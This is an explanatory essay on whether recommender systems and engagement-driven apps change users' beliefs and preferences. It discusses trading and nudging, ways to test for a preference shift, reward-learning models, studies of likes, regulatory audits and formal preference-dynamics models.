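# Whether software that trades with users or nudges them changes their preferences and utility over time

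## What do trading and nudging mean here, and what counts as a changed preference?

Recommender systems, online shops, investing apps and chatbots choose what to show a person, record what the person does, and use that record to adjust what they show next. On a video site, for example, a program picks a page of thumbnails from a very large catalogue. When a user clicks on one and watches most of the video, the program logs the click and the minutes watched, revises its estimates of what she is likely to click on, and shows her a slightly different page the next evening. After a few months, she watches things she had never looked for before. Her behaviour has changed, but it is much harder to establish whether her preferences have changed too, and economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what would count as an answer.

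Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) supplied much of the vocabulary for this question in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. They call the program on the video site an intelligent software agent, or software agent. It has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that serve a goal, and updates the model from the results. In the cases they study, the environment is a human user, and the agent earns its reward only if she does something, such as clicking, buying or going for a run, so its success depends on its influence over her.

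The system reward is the quantity the agent's designers built it to increase, such as clicks, watch time or sales. The user reward is whatever the person gets out of the exchange, such as entertainment, a discount or the approval of friends. Designers often treat engagement, meaning observed activity like clicks and minutes spent, as a measure of both. Burr and colleagues object that "maximise relevance for the user" and "maximise the click-through rate" are different goals, though the technical literature tends to conflate them.

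### Beliefs, utilities and the ways to influence a choice

Burr and colleagues describe the agent and the user with the same piece of decision theory. Someone in situation $s_i$ considers an action $a$, which could lead to any of several outcomes $s_j$. The expected utility of the action is

$$EU(a, s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j)$$

and the decision-maker takes the action for which this sum is largest. $P$ stands for beliefs: how likely each outcome is, given the action. $U$ is the utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the decision-maker prefers them. Nobody works through this sum before clicking on a video, and most software does not either. Both rely on heuristics, shortcuts that give decent answers in familiar settings. The formula is still useful because it separates what a person thinks will happen from what she wants to happen. It also brings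 out a difference between the two parties. Designers choose the agent's $U$ and leave it alone, while its $P$ moves with the data. In the human user, both can move.

Coercion removes actions or attaches conditions to them, as when a site prevents the user from skipping a promotional video. Deception leaves the actions available but misleads the user about their results. For example, a reader who clicks on clickbait is choosing sensibly, given a false belief about what the link leads to. Burr and colleagues class all other influence as persuasion, which they divide into trading and nudging.

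Trading here means offering an option that the agent's model predicts will benefit both sides. For example, a news site shows a reader the article she is most likely to value, so she gets the article and the site gets the visit. A discount is also a trade, since it changes how much the user gains from the purchase. This sense of trading is unrelated to automated securities trading. The agent estimates the user's utility function but doesn't adopt it as its own goal. It benefits the user as a means to increase the system reward, so the trade stays good for her only as long as what benefits her also increases that reward.

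Nudging influences users through how options are presented. It relies on their habits and biases, without deception, coercion or a significant change in what they gain from each option. For example, a recommender nudges when it uses social pressure to get someone to share a news item. Nudging may leave the user better or worse off. Many online interactions are both trades and nudges, because even a good recommendation has to appear somewhere on the page, and items at the top get more clicks than items at the bottom.

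The effects so far are first-order, meaning that they change the user's present action but not her beliefs or utility function. Burr and colleagues also describe second-order effects, which are lasting changes in the user after long interaction. These can alter her beliefs, $P$, or her utility function, $U$. Her beliefs change if, for example, her feed carries one side of an argument and she comes to think that most people hold that view. Her utility function changes when repeated exposure to something rewarding makes her want it more; their example is behavioural addiction. An agent rewarded for immediate clicks may cause either change without anyone intending it.

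They also asked whether software could change $U$, and so what people want, by exploiting weak points in human reward systems. Software now hands out rewards automatically and repeatedly, and some of these rewards are as unpredictable as a slot machine's. In 2018 they found "insufficient evidence to settle the matter", and most of the studies they knew of covered only a small part of the question.

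Burr and colleagues point out that an agent can infer from a click that an item was rewarding enough to click, but not why. Researchers who study click logs have the same problem, so more of this data would not help them much.

### Six ways to end up watching more cooking videos

A preference shift is a change in how a person ranks the same options while information, prices and presentation stay the same. The condition is strict because many other things can change a choice. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doxastic preference change, which follows from a change in belief, from valuational change, which starts in the person's basic evaluations. For example, someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities, and then stops believing that it does, may well switch brands even though she cares about her teeth as much as before.

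When a user's choices change, it can be hard to tell which of several causes is responsible. Suppose the user of the video site chooses each evening between a comedy clip and a cooking video. She knows the comedy clip will give her a utility of 5. A good cooking video would give her 10 and a dull one 0, and she thinks the chance of a good one is 0.3. The cooking video therefore has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she picks comedy. Six months later, she picks cooking nearly every evening. At least six different histories could explain this change.

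She may have learned something. The recommendations led her to a few excellent channels, and she now puts the chance of a good video at 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her $P$ has changed while her $U$ has stayed the same. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models recommendation this way: users know little about most items, a recommendation carries information about an item's value, and consuming one item changes what the user believes about similar ones. A user in such a model can end up watching much more cookery without any change in her tastes. To detect this, a researcher has to ask about beliefs before the choice. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way to do so on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, where members state how much they expect to like films they have not seen. An earlier field experiment on the site had found that recommendations change these expectations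 and that the expectations predict what people go on to watch. Recommendations therefore do affect choices through beliefs, at least for films, and a study that ignores this effect could misreport changed beliefs as changed tastes. These beliefs are hard to collect, though. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, report that members left 98.8% of the site's 3.0 million prompts unanswered.

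Another possibility is that the price changed. The operator now gives loyalty points worth 3 to her for watching a cooking video, so watching one is worth 3 + 3 = 6. Price here includes time and trouble, so removing the advertisements from cooking videos would also be a price change. The natural check is to take the reward away. If she goes straight back to comedy, she was watching cooking videos for the points. If she carries on, the cause is less clear, because the points may have got her to watch enough cooking videos to find out that they are good, in which case the explanation is again information.

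The agent can change what she chooses by changing what she notices, without changing how much she values any option. Suppose the comedy clip has slid off the bottom of the screen. She now chooses between a cooking video, worth 3 to her, and closing the page, worth 2, so she watches the cooking video. She would have chosen the comedy clip if she had seen it. Nudges often work this way. A researcher can test for this by offering her both videos on a page the agent does not control, for instance with their titles side by side and equal in size.

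When she chooses out of habit, she doesn't compare the options. She sits down after dinner, opens the site and taps the cooking tile because she did that yesterday. One way to test for habit is to move the choice away from its usual cue, by having her choose on another device and at another time of day, after a few weeks' break, and asking her to think before picking. If she then picks comedy, her ranking never changed.

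Not everyone would accept that last step. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking, and the framework of behaviour it draws on counts habits among the automatic processes. By this definition, a strong cooking habit may already be a new preference. Economists' habit models also blur the distinction between habit and preference, because in them past consumption makes present consumption more attractive. The broad definition is reasonable, since behaviour and preference influence each other and a habit may be the first stage of a taste. But the narrower one has a practical advantage, because it separates a habit that disappears when its cue does from a ranking that survives in a new setting, and the two predict different results in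 an experiment.

The user may also be training the algorithm. She finds tonight's cooking video no better than before, but she thinks that clicking on it will clear the gossip out of her feed, and she values that improvement at 3, so the total is again 3 + 3 = 6. This behaviour seems to be common. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, documented it in a large online survey. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, produced it in an experiment with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about people's music preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who read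 that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it learned mainly from listening time.

Cen and colleagues controlled the songs the player actually recommended, so a better or worse feed could not account for the difference. In their model, a naive user picks whatever behaviour gives the most utility now, while a strategic user with the same utility function maximises total utility over all future rounds. Behaviour also differed between participants who expected recommendations and those who did not, which suggests testing the cooking case by telling the user that tonight's clicks will not count and seeing what she watches. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they changed their behaviour to influence recommendations on their own platforms, and some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much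 of it. An experiment with one purpose-built player cannot establish how large the effect is on a commercial site, but it does show that users may click differently to influence what the algorithm recommends, even when their preferences have not changed.

In the remaining case, her preference really changes. A good cooking video used to be worth 10 to her and is now worth 20. She still thinks only three in ten are any good, so the expected value of the next one is 0.3 × 20 = 6. The logs would look the same if she had instead learned about better channels. We could tell the two cases apart by asking her how likely the next video is to be good. She would answer 0.3 if her preference had changed and 0.6 if she had learned about better channels.

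No single observation establishes that a user's preferences have shifted. The researcher needs the user's ranking of the options from before the months of use and another from after. On both occasions, the user's beliefs, the rewards and the display must be the same, the usual cue must be absent, and the user must have nothing to gain from steering the feed. The researcher also needs a baseline, meaning how the user's preferences would have developed without the system. People take up cooking because they move house or have children, for example. The only good way to avoid attributing such changes to the software is to include a comparison group that did not use the site, preferably one assigned at random.

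The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, can explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists then dropped the subject of preference change. The encyclopedia gives two reasons to doubt their view. Formal models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong constraints, so it is doubtful that they can cover every case, and ideas such as self-restraint or the refinement of taste make little sense if preferences never really change. Still, a preference shift is hard to prove, because researchers infer it by ruling out other explanations, and a sceptic can always propose one more belief that nobody measured. A study that has ruled out four of the five rival explanations deserves more weight than one that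 has ruled out none, but very few will rule out all five.

### Watching what people choose and asking what they want

Each of these tests requires a way to infer how a person ranks her options. Economists have traditionally used her choices. In the simplest form of this approach, called revealed preference, they infer that she ranks X at least as high as Y if she chooses X when Y was also available.

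The trouble is that the rest of the menu matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who turns down the only apple in the bowl out of politeness, but takes the apple when there is an orange as well. Her choices reverse and her taste for apples is the same throughout. A recommender puts up a new menu every evening, so a good deal of what looks like changing taste in its logs could be of this sort. Franklin and colleagues cite a more basic obstacle, a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can recover both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from behaviour alone without making normative assumptions. A user who watches cookery until two in the morning may love it, or may be bad at stopping. (Which of her selves ought to judge is a question about welfare, and a separate one.)

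The alternative is to ask people what they prefer. Stated preferences are also flawed, because people do not always answer honestly and the wording of the question affects the answer. Two recent experiments give some idea of how much is lost by asking, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The AI model correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices from their earlier ones, and 71% from their written instructions. As few as two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Instructions that another AI wrote after facing the same lotteries worked about as well as the full choice data, so participants' instructions fell short largely because they had trouble putting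 their preferences into words. When participants had to pick whether the agent given their choices or the one given their instructions should act for them, they did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

Chen and colleagues found the reverse in the MovieLens answers. They took 551 cases in which a member had said how much she expected to like a film and then rated it at least a day later. Members' expectations correlated with their ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions, which are based on past behaviour, and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained for the comparison. The advantage was smaller when predicting which of two films a member would rate higher. Among pairs that members later rated differently, their own expectations were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a gap that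 could be due to chance. The sample also covers only members who answered the prompt and then watched and rated the film, a small and probably keen minority.

The results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies tested different things. Ellis and Huang asked for a general rule that would cover future choices. Chen and colleagues used a forecast about one film, and found that a member's earlier forecasts about other films could not replace it. The studies also used different measures of success, later choices in one and later ratings in the other. It is still fairly clear that "How much do you expect to enjoy this video?" is a better question than "Do you like cooking videos?" for finding out whether a video site has changed its users, and that choices made outside the site from a fixed menu are worth collecting too.

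Both methods assume that people already have a ranking for the researcher to find. Many psychologists doubt this. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering. His evidence includes preference reversals, in which two ways of asking that should be equivalent give systematically different answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review later research in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that measuring a preference is itself an intervention. People rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or price them, and they view a medical treatment more favorably when its description gives survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates.

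*Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports six experiments in which an irrelevant number, sometimes taken from the participant's social security number, strongly influenced what people would first pay for familiar products or simple experiences. Their later valuations were consistent with the first, with higher values for more or better items, so they seemed to come from a stable preference. If this were generally true, a platform that controlled someone's first encounter with a kind of product could set their valuations for a long time afterwards without their behaviour looking odd.

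That claim is probably too strong. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, meta-analysed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, and note that the early work found strong, consistent effects but later work found weaker and less consistent ones. Arbitrary numbers seem to affect valuations less than the first experiments implied. Much evidence besides anchoring supports the broader finding that the form of a question affects the answer.

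Construction also matters more for some preferences than for others. Kanwal and Tran note that choosing changes later evaluations most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. A person who has cooked for thirty years will probably give much the same answer however the question is worded, but someone who recently discovered cooking videos through a recommendation may have had no ranking until they had to choose on a page or answer a questionnaire.

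With preferences of that kind, a person may have had no stored ranking in March. A changed preference then means a change in the answer she reliably gives to the same question, with the same wording and options. The first questionnaire can also create the preference that the second one measures. A sound design therefore includes asking the comparison group identical questions on both dates, so that any effect of the questions occurs in both groups.

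## How do these systems give out rewards?

A recommender gives out rewards through the same cycle as the video site. It shows something, logs the response and revises its estimates. Suppose a news app can show one of two articles at the top of its screen. The software agent shows the reader the one she seems more likely to click, then logs a system reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

The agent can revise its estimate with a simple rule. If it moves the estimate one hundredth of the way towards each result, a click raises an estimate of 10% to 10.9%, and a scroll past lowers it to 9.9%. Over many displays, the estimate settles near the true click rate. The agent also has to show articles it has little data on, to find out whether any of them does better. Burr and colleagues mention bandit algorithms, which divide their displays between exploring new options and exploiting the ones that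 have worked so far. The name compares the software to a gambler playing slot machines, or one-armed bandits.

Suppose one of the two articles is relevant to the reader and the other has a more enticing headline. The figures are invented, and an article she ignores counts as worth nothing to her.

| | Relevant article | Enticing article |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 14% |
| Value to the user per click | 3 | 1 |
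| Clicks per 1,000 displays | 100 | 140 |
| Expected value to the user per display | 0.30 | 0.14 |

After a thousand displays of each article, the enticing one has about 40 more clicks, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. From then on, the agent mostly shows that article. The site gets 40% more clicks, but the reader's expected value per display falls from 0.30 to 0.14. The agent has done its job correctly, because its log records only clicks, not the value the reader gets from each article (3 for one and 1 for the enticing one).

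Clicks are sometimes a reasonable guide. If the enticing article had been worth more than about 2.1 per click, the reader would have gained from the switch too. A site could also ask readers what they thought of each article, but Burr and colleagues point out that tracking clicks is often cheaper.

How long the cycle continues depends partly on how the reward affects the user's need. In what Burr and colleagues call negative feedback, the reward reduces the need. Someone who has booked a holiday has little reason to keep looking at hotels, and someone who finds the right link leaves the search engine. In positive feedback, the reward brings the user back for more. For example, a user who enjoys a certain kind of clip returns to look for similar ones, and her clicks teach the agent how to reward her.

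### Rewards that work as trades

To offer a good trade, the agent needs some idea of what the user values. A hotel site can ask her whether she cares more about location or price. A social network usually infers her interests from what she reads, while the designers of a price comparison site may assume that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Many recommenders also use data from other people. In collaborative filtering, the program finds users with similar records and recommends what they liked, without needing any information about the items. Content-based filtering compares the items instead, so a user who plays a lot of piano music gets more piano music. Either way, much of the user's reward is saved effort, since she could never search the whole catalogue herself.

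A shop can also tailor a discount to one customer. Say it buys a pan for £20, sells it for £30, and predicts that a customer would pay at most £28. A personal £5 coupon leads her to buy the pan, which leaves her £3 better off and the shop £5 better off. But the shop can also use the same data against a customer who would pay £40. She gains £10 at the normal price, and would gain only £2 if the shop could raise the price to £38 for her alone. She would still buy the pan and benefit, so this also counts as a trade. A shop that can estimate more accurately what each customer would pay can keep more of the gain for itself.

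Software can reward a shopper with a discount, which Burr and colleagues describe as a possible use of dynamic pricing. In dynamic pricing, software changes prices as conditions change and, in some special cases, adapts them to one person in real time. A discount might also change how the shopper buys after it ends, but that is a separate question.

Operators create points and prize draws to use as rewards. Points that a user can spend are much like a discount, but points that only raise her rank on a list are worth whatever she thinks the rank is worth. A prize draw gives rewards unpredictably. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, counts prize draws and push notifications among "digital engagement practices", the features that investing apps use to keep customers engaged. It found worse returns among people whose apps used these practices heavily.

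The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) gives more examples from the regulator's research, including leaderboards of the best-performing traders and messages that celebrate each trade. These messages are hard to classify. They don't change the trade's financial payoff, so they look like nudges, but a customer who enjoys the congratulations has received a small reward. Approval from a chatbot is hard to classify for the same reason.

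### Nudges, and nudges that adapt

A default is the simplest nudge to build. *The prevalence and potential harm of defaults in online shopping*, a piece of British government research, defines defaults broadly to include options that a retailer has preselected, options that only look preselected, and options made more prominent than the rest. Shoppers can pick something else, but may not if they are in a hurry. Autoplay is also a default. The next video starts unless the viewer stops it, so leaving takes more effort than continuing to watch.

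Other nudges bring users back to the app. A notification reminds someone of the app when she is thinking about something else. A streak counts the consecutive days she has used the app and resets to zero if she misses one. After sixty days, missing a day feels like a loss, although the lesson or game itself has not changed. Social comparison lets her measure herself against other people, as when an energy company tells a household how much energy its neighbours use.

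Many nudges help people. *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, notes that firms often help consumers by displaying relevant products prominently and removing friction. Regulators are most concerned about features that prolong use. *Addictive online design* (2026), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews these features and the psychology behind them. It treats problematic use as a possible result, though there are gaps and disagreements in the evidence.

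Software can give each user a different nudge and keep changing it, whereas a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer the same way. The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this kind of software nudging a "hypernudge" in a 2017 article of that name. The software tracks how a person responds and uses that, along with data from all its users, to redesign the choices it presents to her. This is the same cycle as in the news app, except that the agent chooses the presentation as well as the article.

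An app might send some notifications at 8 a.m. and others at 9 p.m. If a user opens 4% of the morning ones and 12% of the evening ones, the agent will send most notifications in the evening. She may have more free time then, or she may be tired and less able to resist, but the log looks the same in both cases.

Burr and colleagues describe a fitness tracker that serves its user by learning when to remind her of a promise to go to bed earlier. They also describe game developers who monitor players' attention and adjust the game just before a player loses interest and quits, which probably doesn't serve the player. The aim is most likely to keep her in front of the parts that cost money.

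In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported the best-known results on personalised persuasion, from online studies that reached 3.5 million people. Burr and colleagues cite their finding that advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones, and regard it as clear evidence that software can significantly control behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong. The figures are for the largest effects, and in 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the studies had not assigned people to advertisements at random. Facebook's delivery system partly determined who saw which advertisement, so the people who saw the matched ones may have been more likely to click anyway.

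Burr and colleagues say that most companies at the time used cruder methods, such as Amazon favouring the Kindle edition over the paperback.

### Why unpredictable rewards might hold attention

Many of the rewards in these systems are unpredictable. A user can't tell whether the next video will be any good or how many people will like her photograph. Critics often compare these systems to slot machines. The comparison is based on a finding from B. F. Skinner's laboratory that animals keep responding at a high and steady rate when they get food after an unpredictable number of responses.

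A standard learning rule shows what is different about an unpredictable reward:

$$V \leftarrow V + a(r - V)$$

$V$ is the reward a person expects from an action, such as opening an app, and $r$ is the reward she gets. The prediction error is $r - V$. After each action, her expectation moves by a fraction $a$ of the error, where $a$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The news app used the same rule to update its estimates of click rates, with $a = 0.01$.

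Suppose $a$ is 0.1 and the user starts with no expectations, so $V = 0$. One app gives her a reward of 1 every time she opens it. Her expectation rises to 0.1 after the first visit, 0.19 after the second, and 0.96 after the thirtieth. By then the app hardly surprises her, because the prediction error is only 0.04.

A second app gives her 4 on one visit in four, at random, and nothing on the others. The average reward is again 1, and her expectation $V$ again ends up around 1. When $V$ is 1, a win produces an error of +3 and raises $V$ to 1.3, and a miss produces an error of −1 and lowers it to 0.9. These errors cancel out on average, since ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1, but they continue however long she uses the app.

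Persistent errors in predicting rewards could matter because the brain appears to track them. In recordings from monkeys, Wolfram Schultz and others found that many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. An app with unpredictable rewards may therefore keep triggering this signal, whereas a predictable app soon stops.

The rule does not explain why anyone would prefer the second app, though. Both apps have an expected reward of about 1, so a person who chose by $V$ alone would on average have no reason to open one more than the other. She might prefer the unpredictable app because she learns faster from wins than from misses. If $a$ is 0.2 after a win and 0.1 after a miss, her expectation of the unpredictable app hovers around 1.6, well above its actual average reward, while her expectation of the steady app still settles at 1. Or she might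 enjoy the suspense, which is a reward that the example leaves out.

$V$ is a learned expectation, so a rise in $V$ is a change in the user's beliefs, not her tastes. If her taste for a clip grew, $r$ would rise, and the same clip in the same circumstances would give her more reward than before. The learning rule alone gives no reason to expect that.

### What likes do to people who post

Likes are a convenient way to test these ideas on people, because platforms record both the reward and what the user does next. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms. Their model resembles models of animals pressing levers. In it, posting takes effort and waiting means going without likes, so a person who has been getting likes at a high average rate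 should post again sooner. The timing of real posts fitted this pattern.

Records of this kind can have other explanations. A person on an exciting trip might post more often and also get more likes, without the likes influencing her. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with 176 people that imitated the main features of a social media site and controlled how many likes participants received. People posted sooner when they received likes at a higher rate, so the likes did affect their behaviour.

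This is good evidence that people learn from social rewards, but it supports only part of the slot machine comparison. The model depends on the average rate of likes, and the experiment changed how many likes people got. The other part is the claim that unpredictability itself keeps people going. To test that, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same average number of likes, steadily in one and erratically in the other, and compare how often they posted.

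Later work extended the result to what people post. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and ran two experiments with 240 people in all. Users who received likes and shares for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again. The effect was weaker in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common and users seemed to follow the local norm whatever feedback they got, so reward learning is not the only influence on what people post.

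Responses to likes also appear to depend on age. In *Youths' Sensitivity to Social Media Feedback* (2024), da Silva Pinho and colleagues applied a similar model to Instagram posts and found that adolescents responded more strongly than adults did.

All three studies are about people who post. Someone who watches videos without posting receives no likes, and her rewards are much harder to measure because no log records how much she enjoyed each clip. The studies also don't show whether likes came to matter more to the people who received them.

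### How common these designs are now

In a late 2026 audit for the UK government, researchers followed set tasks on 630 simulated shopping journeys across seven platforms and recorded every design feature that could shape a purchase. They found an average of 15.7 different features per journey (Salvador, 2026, *UK shopping study finds pressure cues vary across platforms and stages*).

That average covers more than manipulative tricks. It includes reviews and ratings, which appeared on product pages in 96% of the journeys that reached one, and messages confirming that an item has gone into the basket, which the researchers recorded in 81%. Both can be useful to a shopper.

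The seven platforms differed most in their use of games and interruptions. Depending on the platform, the researchers found gamified promotions, such as a discount that the shopper has to play for, in 0% to 99% of shopping journeys, and pop-ups and prompts in 0% to 87%. Seven platforms are too few to represent British retail as a whole, and the researchers did not measure how shoppers responded.

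Finance Watch, a public-interest group in Brussels, commissioned the other audit from a behavioural science company, The Behaviouralist. Between April and June 2026, researchers examined the apps and websites of 24 banks and trading platforms in Germany, Spain, Czechia and Hungary. They found more than 100 instances of design that steered customers towards choices that might not serve them, an average of over four per firm, according to *58% of finfluencer posts give weak risk warnings, Finance Watch finds* (Rijo, 2026). In 40 of these, the firm guided users to the options it preferred. The researchers also recorded countdown timers and price alerts.

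The group commissioned the work because it wants the European Commission to ban such practices in its planned Digital Fairness Act. The researchers rated each practice by its likely effect on consumers and did not observe customers using the apps. Still, they kept screenshots and used standard templates, so the basic count is probably reliable for what they could see.

Some features were inaccessible without payment or an active trading account, and the project was too short to capture personalised features, tailored recommendations or the notifications that an app sends after weeks of use. An auditor can find a countdown timer in an afternoon, but she would need a customer's phone or the firm's records to find that an app had moved a notification to nine in the evening because that customer responds to it then.

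## How could repeated interaction change a preference?

The learning rule for $V$ changes only what a user expects, while in other models her tastes themselves can change. The predictions of these other models conflict on fairly basic points, such as whether a person who keeps seeing videos she dislikes will come to like them, and whether any change lasts after she stops seeing them.

### Biased assimilation

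Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a video and its viewer with two lists of numbers, or vectors. Each number in the video's vector $q$ measures some feature, such as how much cookery it contains, and the matching number in the user's vector $p$ measures how much she likes that feature. Both vectors have length 1, so her rating of the video, $p^\top q$, is the cosine of the angle between them. A rating of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is indifference and −1 is complete dislike. Each time she watches $q$, her preferences change:

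$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how impressionable she is, and $\propto$ means that the result is scaled back to length 1. Because her rating appears in the update, her preferences move towards a video she likes and away from one she dislikes, a pattern called biased assimilation. Dean and Morgenstern took the rule from models of how opinions polarise. A taste for cookery may not behave like a political opinion, so the rule's psychological basis is weaker for entertainment than for news.

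If the site keeps showing the same video, the result is easy to derive. Split $p$ into a part that points along $q$, of length $\cos\theta$, and a part at right angles to it, of length $\sin\theta$. The update multiplies the first part by $1+\eta$ and leaves the other alone, and the rescaling changes both in the same proportion. So

$$\tan\theta_{t+1} = \frac{\tan\theta_t}{1+\eta}$$

Take $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting cosine of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees with a tangent of 1.732. After 10 showings the tangent is $1.732/1.1^{10} = 0.668$ and the cosine is 0.83. After 30 showings the cosine is 0.995, so a mild liking has become a nearly perfect match. A user who starts at −0.5 goes the other way, to −0.83 and then −0.995. (The paper's first proposition prints the exponent for the squared tangent as $-t$, but the recursion in its proof gives $-2t$, which agrees with these figures.)

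In this model, a site can easily get high ratings by choosing any video the user likes at all and showing it forever, so it needs to learn very little about its users. In the example, her ratings fall short of 1 by a total of about 4.5, however long this continues, whereas with fixed tastes they would fall short by 0.5 at every showing. This does not show whether a learning system would find this policy.

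The effect on a population depends on personalisation. If everyone sees the same item, users split into two groups, at $q$ and $-q$. If each user sees the closest item in the catalogue, users bunch up around the available items and the small differences between users disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse.

They also looked for a way to recommend items without changing the user's preference. Always showing the closest item fails unless it matches her preference exactly, because her preference slowly turns towards it. Their method picks items at random, with probabilities chosen so that the sideways pulls on her preference cancel on average. Suppose her preference lies halfway between cooking and travel, 30 degrees from each. If the site shows only cooking, her preference eventually turns the full 30 degrees. If it picks cooking or travel by tossing a coin, her preference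 stays close to where it began. The method stops working when the items are more than 45 degrees from her preference, because any accidental turn then tends to grow.

For larger catalogues, the site has to choose probabilities $\alpha_i$ so that the user's starting preference is the leading eigenvector of $\sum_i \alpha_i q_i q_i^\top$, which is the direction that the average update stretches most. This is possible only if the catalogue is varied enough. The guarantee also depends on the user becoming less impressionable over time, because with a constant $\eta$ her preference keeps shifting with every video. Choosing the probabilities also requires knowing what she liked at the start. Dean and Morgenstern work out when noise-free ratings contain enough information to recover this, but they leave noisy ratings, the only kind real sites have, to future work.

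### Familiarity, surprise and the return to a baseline

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) wrote a formula for each of three effects from the psychology literature. The user's preference vector is $\pi_t$, the item's vector is $v_t$, and a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the speed of change.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In the formula, the user moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever she sees:

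$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

Her rating does not appear here, so she moves towards even a video she dislikes. Suppose $v$ has length 1, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and she starts with a rating of −0.5. After $t$ showings her rating is $1 - 1.5 \times 0.9^t$, which turns positive at the fourth showing and reaches 0.48 at the tenth. Under biased assimilation, the same user's rating would have fallen to −0.83. Repeatedly showing people something they mildly dislike would therefore be a good way to choose between the two models.

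The human evidence for mere exposure is extensive, but much of it concerns meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment closer to shopping, in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented but plausible products whose proportions varied. Each extra exposure raised ratings of how attractive a product's proportions were by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the display drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, the gain was only 0.03 points.

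In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) object that the formula makes every new taste displace an old one. Someone who discovers the Rolling Stones can still like the Beatles just as much, but a vector that moves towards one band usually moves away from the other. The formula also doesn't account for people tiring of a song.

The second effect, operant conditioning, is Skinner's finding that animals repeat actions that bring rewards. Curmei and colleagues translate this into a response to surprise:

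$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t - \pi_t\big), \qquad s_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is her rating of the current item and $\bar r_t$ is an average of her past ratings that gives recent ones more weight. She moves towards the item if she rates it above that average, and towards its opposite if she rates it below. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts its description.) Suppose she rates a clip at 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.1. If her average is 0, the surprise is $\arctan(0.5) = 0.46$ and she moves 4.6% of the way towards the clip. If her average is 1, the same rating moves her 4.6% of the way towards the clip's opposite.

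This resembles the prediction error $r - V$, except that the error now changes the taste as well as the expectation. In simulations, the formula produces cycles. A recommender finds something the user likes, her taste for it grows, and her expectations rise to match. Then a slight disappointment starts a decline that ends with her liking almost nothing. After a while, her taste grows in another direction. Curmei and colleagues found no sign of such cycles in the psychological literature, which suggests that the formula needs revision.

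The human evidence is also thin. In the paper's example study, an experimenter varied postage, delivery time or price at two online shops, and a significant fraction of participants followed the better deal. This shows people responding to prices, which requires no change in their tastes. Skinner's theory concerns behaviour, and applying it to preferences is an extra assumption, as the paper notes.

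Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction to its usual level. The formula pulls the user back to a fixed baseline $\bar\pi$, whatever the site shows:

$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma\,(\bar\pi - \pi_t)$$

Students who chose a sticker and attached it to an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with the sticker after three days, on a 100-point scale. Ratings of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it, and ratings of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These effects are large for such short exposures, but they only weakly support this formula, because enjoyment fell while people still had the item and ordinary boredom would cause the same decline. To test the baseline, researchers would have to take the item away and see whether preferences returned.

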